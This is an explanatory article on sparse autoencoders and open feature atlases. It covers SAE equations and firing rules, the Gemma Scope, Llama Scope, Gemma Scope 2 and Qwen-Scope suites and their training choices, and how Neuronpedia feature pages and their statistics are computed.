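# Open feature atlases: released sparse-autoencoder suites and browsable feature dashboards

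## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does a feature atlas contain?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Since late 2023, several groups have trained SAEs on language models whose weights anyone can download, and have published the results so that others don't have to repeat the training. A feature atlas is a collection of these dictionaries together with a website, where each direction has a page showing texts that activate it and a short label, usually written by another language model. The atlases are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs.

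### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

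Each layer's attention and MLP parts add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, so the total at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier parts have contributed (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). An activation is the list of numbers at one place in the model for one token. SAE researchers mostly take activations at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token.

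### Why single neurons resist reading

Some neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to interpret by collecting the texts on which their values are high and looking for what those texts share. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different numbers in each position.

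The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a model represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store far more features than it has neurons. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere, and one active feature makes several others look faintly active. This interference stays low if most features are absent most of the time, since they seldom occur together.

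Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

An example with colours shows why sparsity makes such a packing readable. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) represent red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one third red) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) then land on the same point, so they are indistinguishable. If mixtures of all three primaries are ruled out, each point represents only one colour. For d neurons and n features, they prove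 that one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off identify the active features with high probability, provided that the feature directions are well spread and the expected number of active features is at most of the order of d/log n. If the guarantee has to cover every possible combination of active features, the limit falls to the order of √d. These theorems assume that the directions are known, which they are not for a language model.

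Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. In their example, four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and one neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8; if it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. Because of this result, they turned from designing readable models to decomposing ordinary ones after training. Researchers still dispute how far the superposition hypothesis holds for real language models, and a later Anthropic update in the Transformer Circuits Thread left open whether features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

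### The equations

An SAE receives an activation x and computes two things:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a firing rule σ that sets most of the results to zero. Its output f(x) is a long list with one entry for each learned unit. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its entry in f(x), plus a constant. The width of the dictionary is the number of units, typically many times the number of entries in x. Its L0 is the average number of non-zero entries in f(x) per token.

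*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a large set of open SAEs from Google DeepMind, calls these units latents and reserves "feature" for the properties that the model itself is supposed to represent. Earlier papers use "feature" for both, which implicitly assumes that they are the same.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the second is the number of latents that fire, and λ sets their relative weight. The loss has no term for meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether an SAE has recovered the structure someone was looking for is a separate question.

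### Firing rules and weak activations

SAE designs differ most in the activation function σ, and the choice matters mainly for latents that are only slightly active. Weak activations can be much less specific than strong ones. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Only 25% of the tokens are Arabic when the latent is barely active, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5.

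The early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones unchanged, however small. Their loss penalised the sum of the active latents' strengths (the L1 penalty) instead of the number of active latents, because a count changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Since the L1 penalty grows with a latent's strength, it also pushes all activations towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by keeping the same active latents and re-optimising only their strengths. For ReLU SAEs, the re-optimised strengths were on average higher than those the encoder had produced.

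Gao and colleagues' own rule, TopK, keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. Because K fixes the count, no sparsity penalty is needed, and the re-optimised strengths showed no bias. But TopK uses exactly K latents on every token, even when fewer would do, which they consider probably suboptimal.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values below θ become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it on the actual number of active latents. Because that count provides no slope for adjusting the thresholds, they used the values in a narrow window around each threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK ones with the same number of active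 latents. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, combined the two rules by training with TopK and then switching to a fixed threshold, so that a latent is no longer set to zero merely because others are stronger.

A made-up example with an input of three numbers and five latents shows the differences. Let x = (1.1, 1.6, 1.0), let each latent use the same direction for encoding and decoding, and set the biases to zero. Each latent's value before the firing rule is then the dot product of x with its direction. For latent 1, this is 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.94.

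| Latent | Direction | Before the rule | ReLU | ReLU, encoder bias −0.2 | TopK, K = 2 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.74 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −1, 0) | −1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents firing | | | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
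| Squared error | | | 0.023 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With the threshold at 0.5, latents 1 and 2 fire. The reconstruction is 1.94 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.00 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.164, 1.552, 1.0), which leaves an error of (−0.064, 0.048, 0). Latent 3's 0.16 is interference, because its direction partly overlaps that of latent 1. ReLU keeps it, which makes the reconstruction worse here. A lower bias removes it but also weakens latents 1 and 2, and the error rises to 0.086. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe this tradeoff in ReLU between false positives and underestimated strengths. The penalty λ favors dropping a latent only if the penalty saved exceeds the error added. If λ were 0.05, dropping latent 2 would save 0.05 and add 1.0 of squared error, so latent 2 stays.

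TopK and JumpReLU give the same result for this activation, but not for every activation. For x = (0.6, 0.8, 0), latent 1 alone gives a perfect reconstruction, and JumpReLU activates only that latent. TopK with K = 2 must select a second latent, so it also activates latent 3 at 0.48, which results in a squared error of 0.23.

### Transcoders, probes and steering

A transcoder has the same two equations as an SAE but a different target. It takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a few active latents, so it approximates a computation, whereas an SAE describes a single state. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this because, ignoring paths through attention, the influence of one transcoder latent on a later one equals the earlier latent's activation on the current text multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The dot product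 doesn't depend on the text, so it describes the model in general. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer ones, which learn to jointly predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs.

A probe is a simple classifier on activations, often just a weighted sum passed through a logistic function. Training one requires labelled examples of a concept chosen beforehand, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. An SAE is trained without labels or a list of concepts. Probes can also be trained on SAE latents. Gao and colleagues fitted a one-variable probe to every latent for each of 61 classification tasks, to see whether any single latent tracked the concept.

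Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The simplest method replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is a direction, taken from a dictionary or elsewhere, and α is the strength; a negative α pushes the other way. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated guide from Google, describes a second method for SAEs, which raises one latent's value, decodes, and replaces the original activation with the reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this discards whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so any change in the output mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss. Adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation preserves the unreconstructed part.

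### From a dictionary to an atlas

A single dictionary covers one site in one layer, so an atlas needs dictionaries for many layers. It also needs downloadable weights, a page for each latent, and searchable labels. These parts became available over about a year.

Bricken and colleagues published their work on 4 October 2023 with a public, searchable browser for the latents of 90 dictionaries, the widest of which split the model's 512 neurons into 131,072 latents. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely. Its latent 2663 shows why outsiders found the browser persuasive, and *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post for general readers, highlights it. The latent fires on the word "God" and raises the chance that "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla" comes next. The neuron that contributes most to it has a label describing accented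 Latin characters in non-English text.

The model behind that browser had one layer. Meanwhile, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two deeper models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which are small open models from the research group EleutherAI. By December 2023, Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, had released dictionaries for the MLP outputs of all six layers of Pythia-70M and rated them "decent, but not amazing". In their wider set, between 12% and 23% of the latents in each layer ever fired.

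In February 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 dictionaries of 24,576 latents each. Their L0 ranged from about 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, and each took around three hours to train. Bloom generated feature pages automatically and put the latents on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing them. Neuronpedia's list of GPT-2 Small releases now includes one from November 2026. Each dictionary's entry on the site records its model, layer, site and width, and has a box for jumping to any latent by number. Labels also let readers search by meaning. For example, the guide by Hussein and colleagues includes a map of 16,384 labelled latents that readers can query for a concept.

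Other releases covered the remaining sites. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* supplied open dictionaries for the attention outputs of every layer, and in June 2024 OpenAI published its own GPT-2 Small suite and viewer. The widest dictionaries of that year each covered a single layer of a closed model. The largest had 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4, according to He and colleagues. Gemma Scope in August 2024 and Llama Scope in October were the first suites to cover every layer and sublayer of open models with billions of parameters. Lieberum and colleagues considered that coverage essential for circuit analysis, which follows a computation from latent to latent through the model and so needs a dictionary at each step.

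## Which models and layers have released dictionaries, and how were they trained?

Four large suites cover every layer of at least one open model with more than a billion parameters. Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger suite for Gemma 3, the successor to Gemma 2. The newest suite, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers seven models from Alibaba.

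In the table, "three sites" means the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. K stands for 1,024 latents and M for 1,048,576. Published names round these numbers differently, so a "131K" dictionary has the same width as a "128K" one, and "262K" the same as "256K".

| Suite | Model | Layers | Sites | Widths | L0 | Training tokens | Base or instruction-tuned | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
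| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | Three sites, transcoders | 16K, 64K; up to 1M at a few layers | Several per dictionary | 4–16 billion | Base | CC-BY-4.0 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | Three sites | 16K, 128K; up to 1M at a few layers | Several per dictionary | 4–16 billion | Base; three layers also instruction-tuned | CC-BY-4.0 |
| | Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | Residual stream | 128K | Several per dictionary | 8 billion | Base | CC-BY-4.0 |
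| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | Three sites, transcoders | 32K, 128K | – | – | Base | Apache-2.0 |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All | Three sites, transcoders | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 | Not stated | Both | CC-BY-4.0 |
| | The same five | 4 per model | Three sites, transcoders | 16K, 64K, 256K; 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 | Not stated | Both | CC-BY-4.0 |
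| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B | All | Residual stream | 32K or 64K | 50, 100 | 0.5 billion | Base | – |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | All 64 | Residual stream | 80K | 50, 100 | 0.5 billion | Instruction-tuned | – |
| | Qwen3 30B-A3B, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | All | Residual stream | 32K, 128K | 50 (32K), 100 (128K) | 0.5 billion | Base | – |

The licences apply only to the dictionaries. Gemma 2, for example, has its own custom licence, so a user of Gemma Scope has to comply with both licences.

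### How the totals add up

Llama Scope has the simplest layout. It covers 32 layers, with four kinds of dictionary per layer (three sites and a transcoder) and two widths of each, or 256 dictionaries. Half have 32,768 latents and half have 131,072, for a total of about 21 million.

The main part of Gemma Scope has dictionaries of two widths at three sites in each of the 2B model's 26 layers and the 9B model's 42 layers, for a total of 408 dictionaries and about 25 million latents. The published total of more than 30 million latents also includes extra widths at a few layers, among them six dictionaries with about a million latents each, or 6.3 million together. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary at several sparsity levels, which brings the number of released SAEs to over 2,000. They expect many of the latents to overlap.

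Gemma Scope 2 has 12 SAEs and eight transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model. The SAEs cover three sites, with two widths and two values of L0 at each. The transcoders also come in two widths and two values of L0, each with and without a skip connection (explained below). The instruction-tuned version of each model has the same number. The widest dictionaries and the middle values of L0 exist only at four layers per model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model).

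Qwen-Scope's seven models have 28, 36, 24, 32, 64, 48 and 40 layers, or 272 in all. Each layer has two dictionaries, so the release contains 544, which the Qwen Team packages as 14 groups, one for each model and setting. Based on the widths in the table, the dictionaries hold about 37 million latents, or about 26 million if the two sparsity settings of the dense models are counted once, as in Gemma Scope's total.

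The same property of the text can have a latent in each of several neighbouring layers, and in dictionaries of each width and sparsity level, so these totals are not counts of distinct concepts.

### What the suites cost

Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A single dictionary takes fairly little by comparison. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, one training step for a dictionary with 131,072 latents processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that pace, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. The total was large because they repeated the training for every layer, site, width and sparsity level.

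The project saved about 20 PiB of activations to disk. In 32-bit precision, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB. Lieberum and colleagues could instead have run the language model again whenever a dictionary needed training data, but they calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Storing them also let the team retrain dictionaries with a different sparsity penalty whenever they wanted.

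Google DeepMind's second suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first, and training over 1 trillion parameters, according to the announcement of 19 December 2025. Few academic groups could repeat this, so most users have to work with the choices the trainers made.

### Where the dictionaries read the model

In both Google suites, the residual-stream dictionaries are trained on the residual stream after a layer's MLP has added its output. The MLP dictionaries are trained on the MLP's output after normalisation. The attention dictionaries are trained on the concatenated outputs of all the heads, before a matrix mixes them and maps the result to the residual stream. Attention and residual-stream directions are therefore in different spaces, and a user has to multiply an attention direction by that matrix before comparing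 the two.

*Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream. Its dictionaries describe what has accumulated up to a given layer but cannot separate what that layer's attention added from what its MLP added. It also has no transcoders for following a computation through the MLPs. Gemma Scope has transcoders only for the 2B model, whereas Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 have them for every layer.

Layer numbers start at 0 in the Google suites, so "layer 12" is the thirteenth, but at 1 in the Qwen Team's report. When training the dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues skipped the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. The Qwen Team removed extremely large activations, which in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B came mostly from the first token of a sequence. A dictionary's output at these positions means little, because it never learned to reconstruct the activations there.

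### Which text, and how much of it

An SAE can learn a latent only for something that occurs in its training text. Lieberum and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 dictionaries using text from the same distribution as Gemma *1*'s pretraining data. That data was mostly English, which they suggest is why the dictionaries did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used text from Gemma 3's own pretraining distribution.

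Llama Scope's training text is public. The configuration of one of its dictionaries, Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, lists the dataset as SlimPajama, which is open and has 627 billion tokens, and the context length as 1,024 tokens. Anyone can look up the kind of text that shaped its latents, which outsiders can't do for the Google and Qwen suites.

The amount of training text differs more than the widths do. In Gemma Scope, dictionaries with 16K latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Qwen-Scope used 0.5 billion tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, which describes them as a sample from the pretraining data of the corresponding models. The technical report's account of the training gives no token count and mentions only "in-house pretraining data". It is not entirely clear whether each model had its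 own 0.5 billion tokens, but no dictionary can have been trained on more than that unless the team repeated the data.

The amount of training data matters most for rare concepts, since common ones have plenty of examples either way. Something that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 500 times in 0.5 billion tokens and about 8,000 times in 8 billion. The Qwen Team found that almost none of its dictionaries had a noticeable number of latents that never fire, but a latent can fire regularly and still represent a rare concept poorly.

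### Base models and chat models

Most early dictionaries cover base models, but most people use instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. The three suites that cover instruction-tuned models do so in different ways.

For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained residual-stream dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model at layers 9, 20 and 31. They used the same pretraining text as for the base-model dictionaries and added the chat markers for a user's query and a model's reply around it. The model therefore read web documents in chat format rather than real conversations. The base-model dictionaries worked almost as well as these on the chat model's real answers, judged by the effect on its predictions.

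McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two open datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them. They then fine-tuned each base-model dictionary on the resulting activations. This is faster than training from scratch, and because each latent in the chat dictionary starts as a specific latent in the base dictionary, a researcher can compare the two. The two may respond to different texts after fine-tuning, so a label written for the base latent may not fit the chat latent. Because every latent starts from the base model, I also expect features that exist only in the chat model to be harder to capture this way.

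Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, and the other, Qwen3.5 27B, is instruction-tuned. Comparing its dictionaries with those of the 9B model therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of instruction tuning.

### Controlling how many latents fire

Users also have to work with whatever sparsity levels the trainers released. In Gemma Scope, the trainers set the penalty λ, which determined the L0, so they tried a range of penalties and released the results. With TopK, the trainers choose the L0 directly, and the Qwen Team used 50 and 100. For the team's two mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters on each token, the narrow dictionaries all have an L0 of 50 and the wide ones an L0 of 100. If a narrow and a wide dictionary behave differently, a user can't tell whether width or sparsity is responsible.

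For Llama Scope, He and colleagues changed TopK in three ways. The first is the final conversion to a fixed threshold, described above. The second is that they rank latents by activation multiplied by the length of the decoder direction, because this product determines how much a latent adds to the reconstruction. Suppose latent A has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 0.5, while latent B has an activation of 1.5 and a direction of length 1. With K = 1, plain TopK keeps A, which contributes 1.0, while the modified rule keeps B, which contributes 1.5. Third, they start training with a large K and lower it gradually, so more latents are active, and therefore learning, early on.

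For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU but replaced the penalty on the number of active latents with one on the distance from a target L*:

λ · (2/L*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50, a token that activates 60 latents and a token that activates 40 both incur a penalty of 4λ. The old penalty always favoured fewer latents, whereas this one pulls the number towards the target from both sides. This gives dictionaries from different layers similar, predictable L0 values. But as written, the formula also discourages the dictionary from using very few latents on a simple token, and the freedom to do so was one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK.

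A second penalty targets latents that fire very often. Gemma Scope had a cluster of these, and McDougall and colleagues found that an aggressive version of the penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This makes the dictionary easier to browse, because frequent latents tend to be somewhat harder to interpret. But since the penalty removes such latents, their absence is not evidence about Gemma 3 itself. If the model represents something on a third of all tokens, the dictionary has to express it in some other way.

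Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card for the 4B chat model recommends a medium L0 of 30 to 60 and a width of 64K or 256K latents for most purposes. Those settings are available only at the four selected depths. At other layers, the choices are an L0 of about 10 or about 100 and a width of 16K or 256K.

McDougall and colleagues gave a few dictionaries a further round of training, this time on the model's predictions as well as its activations. They inserted the reconstruction into the running model and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved (the KL divergence). The loss was

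(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL,

where MSE is the reconstruction error and β sets the balance. The factor α rescales the second term to the size of the first, so β = 1 gives them equal weight at any layer. The aim is to favour latents that matter to the model's output over those that only help to reproduce its activations.

The Qwen Team added an auxiliary loss to address latents that never fire. The loss follows Gao and colleagues, has a weight of 1/32, and trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones don't.

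### Matryoshka training

Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, which is meant to reduce *feature absorption*, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one fires instead.

A small example shows how the ordinary loss causes absorption. Let g be a direction for "this word starts with S" and w a direction for the word "snake", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the word "snake", the activation is g + w. The dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

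- One latent for g and another for w both fire. The penalty is 2λ.
- A single "snake" latent has the direction g + w, and the general latent stays silent. The penalty is λ.

Training favours the second arrangement because it uses fewer active latents. The resulting latent seems to stand for "starts with S" but doesn't fire on "snake".

Matryoshka training puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

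Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty,

where the sum runs over a few values of m, up to the full width. Suppose that the smallest group contains the general latent but not the "snake" latent. In the first arrangement, this group reconstructs g and misses w, an error of 1. In the second it reconstructs nothing, an error of 2. Absorption still saves λ but now costs an extra 1, so it no longer pays unless λ is larger than 1.

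The order of the latents is therefore somewhat informative. McDougall and colleagues found that low-numbered latents fire considerably more often than later ones, though the ordering isn't strict. A user who wants the broad latents first can start from the beginning of the list, which wouldn't help with an ordinary SAE.

The method's smallest groups have too few latents for everything the model represents, and a dictionary that is too narrow tends to blend features that often occur together, a problem known as feature hedging. In *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a release of dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 1B, David Chanin reports that hedging and absorption pulled the encoder in opposite directions in toy models. Chanin therefore let the losses of the larger groups also adjust the latents in the smaller ones, so that the two effects would partly offset each other.

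### Dictionaries that span several layers

A property that one layer writes to the residual stream is usually still there several layers later. Dictionaries trained separately on those layers will each use a latent to represent it, and nothing links those latents. Google's second suite includes two kinds of dictionary that address this.

A *crosscoder* reconstructs the activations of several layers with one shared set of latents. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover the residual stream at the four selected depths. Each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. McDougall and colleagues call this "weakly causal" because information from a later layer isn't used to reconstruct an earlier one.

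A *cross-layer transcoder* applies the same idea to the MLPs. If fₖ is the list of latent activations that layer k's encoder produces, the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} fₖ + b_ℓ

so a latent that reads layer 3 can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. When researchers trace a computation, one such latent can replace a chain of near-copies, and McDougall and colleagues did get smaller graphs than with per-layer transcoders.

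The price is a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers. A model with 26 layers needs 351 of them, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders, and a model with 62 layers needs 1,953. Google released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B. (The card for the 4B model describes a folder for them, but its own overview gives the same two sizes.)

To save training time, McDougall and colleagues built the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. Joining these directly produced many duplicate latents, so the researchers went through the layers from first to last, took the leading latents from each Matryoshka dictionary, and after each choice excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They then began training with a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

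*Skip connections* are a simpler addition, available for both kinds of transcoder. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, meaning that a single matrix can approximate it. A skip transcoder has such a matrix alongside its latents:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The latents then only have to describe the rest, and the prediction improves at the same L0. But the part of a computation that passes through W_skip has no latents, and therefore no feature pages. Anyone tracing a computation through a skip transcoder should check how large that part is.

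### Smaller releases and gaps

Outside the four suites, individual researchers and small companies have trained dictionaries for newer or larger models, but usually for only one or a few layers.

Llama 3.3 70B is the largest model with an open dictionary on Neuronpedia's list. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for it and for Llama 3.1 8B, following earlier work in which it trained on the chat dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. Neuronpedia lists the 70B release as a single SAE, which is enough to search for concepts or try steering, but not to follow a computation from layer to layer.

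In September 2025, Andy Arditi published residual-stream dictionaries with 128K latents for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page opens at layer 11, and Neuronpedia's *7-RESID-POST-AA* and *15-RESID-POST-AA* entries cover layers 7 and 15. Neuronpedia's *fall update* also describes dictionaries that came out of a project on misaligned personas and cover selected layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

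The Gemma 4 dictionaries on Neuronpedia, in *Gemma 4 SAEs*, are Chanin's work from June 2026 and use Matryoshka training. Neuronpedia has no Gemma 4 counterpart to Gemma Scope. The dictionary for the 31B model covers layer 30 of 60 and has 128K latents. Another, for the much smaller E2B, covers layer 17 and has 64K latents. At least some of the latents are still unlabeled.

Gemma 4 E2B has better coverage outside Neuronpedia. *gemma-loupe*, a release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has a TopK dictionary with 49,152 latents for each of the model's 35 layers, along with the texts that activate each latent most. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* has JumpReLU dictionaries for the instruction-tuned version and releases each layer's dictionary when its training finishes. Other models with only one layer on Neuronpedia, or none, may also have dictionaries elsewhere.

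As of October 2026, the remaining entries on Neuronpedia's list include one SAE each for the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, from the research institute Allen AI, and Chanin's SAEs for Qwen3.5. The list also includes a set from the Fudan team for a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 27B appear in the site's list of models, which also covers other tools, but neither name appears in any listed SAE release. The larger gpt-oss-120b is absent from the site, as are all models from Mistral and from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. Gemma 3 27B is still the newest large model with dictionaries at every layer and activation site, because Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for newer models cover only the residual stream.

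## What does a feature page show, and how is each part computed?

Latent 16155 in one of Gemma Scope's dictionaries has the label "references to dogs and associated activities or characteristics". The dictionary covers the residual stream after layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B and has 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 78. The latent's page on Neuronpedia shows this label, example texts, a histogram of activations, the share of tokens on which the latent fires, lists of tokens it promotes and suppresses, and a box for testing other texts. A language model wrote the label, and everything else comes from running Gemma on text or multiplying its weights.

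According to Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, each latent has an identifier made up of the model, the dictionary and a number, in this case gemma-2-2b@16-gemmascope-res-16k:16155. The number is only the latent's position in its dictionary, so latent 16155 in a separately trained dictionary will usually be unrelated to dogs.

### Example texts

To make the page, software runs a fixed collection of texts through the model, takes the residual stream after layer 16 at every token, and applies the dictionary's encoder. This gives each latent one activation value per token, usually zero. The page highlights the tokens in each example according to these values, to show which ones activated the latent and how strongly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has public dashboards that print the values. In one example, the activation is 0.83 on "this", 0.56 on a colon and 1.30 on "Top".

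The collection behind the dog page has 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. Storing the activations of all 16,384 latents on every token would take 77 billion numbers, nearly all of them zero. To avoid this, *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), the software that generates data for the site, processes the latents in batches, with 64 per batch in its sample code. Each latent's page keeps only a few texts.

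Because weak activations are often less specific than strong ones, many dashboards include weaker examples as well as the strongest. They usually divide the range between zero and the feature's maximum activation into intervals and show a few texts from each. For example, Stanford NLP Group's *Concept* page for "elements related to numerical data and calculations" has numbered sections called subsample intervals.

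### Histogram and density

The histogram shows how many tokens fall into each band of activation strength, excluding zeros. It covers the whole collection, so it can show whether the strong examples at the top of the page are typical or rare.

The density is the share of tokens on which the latent fires at all. For the dog latent it is 0.114%, or about one token in 880. Over 4.7 million tokens, that is roughly 5,400 activations, and a reader sees only a small sample of them.

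The average density in a dictionary is its L0 divided by its width. Here it is 78/16,384, or 0.48%, so the dog latent fires about a quarter as often as the average latent. The same dictionary's latent 1633, which promotes colons, is close to the average, with a density of 0.469% on its Neuronpedia page.

### Promoted and suppressed tokens

A language model predicts the next token by multiplying the final residual stream by an output matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called a logit, and a token with a higher logit is more probable. To find the tokens that a latent promotes, the software multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the same matrix, as if the direction were the final residual stream. Researchers call this technique the logit lens.

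The dog latent's highest scores are 1.55 for "dogs", 1.43 for "dog" and 1.37 for "Dog". Its lowest are −0.70 for "anovich" and −0.64 for "merid", which have no obvious connection to dogs or to each other.

In a made-up model with only three numbers in its residual stream, a latent with direction d = (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives "dogs" a score of 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.3 = 1.50.

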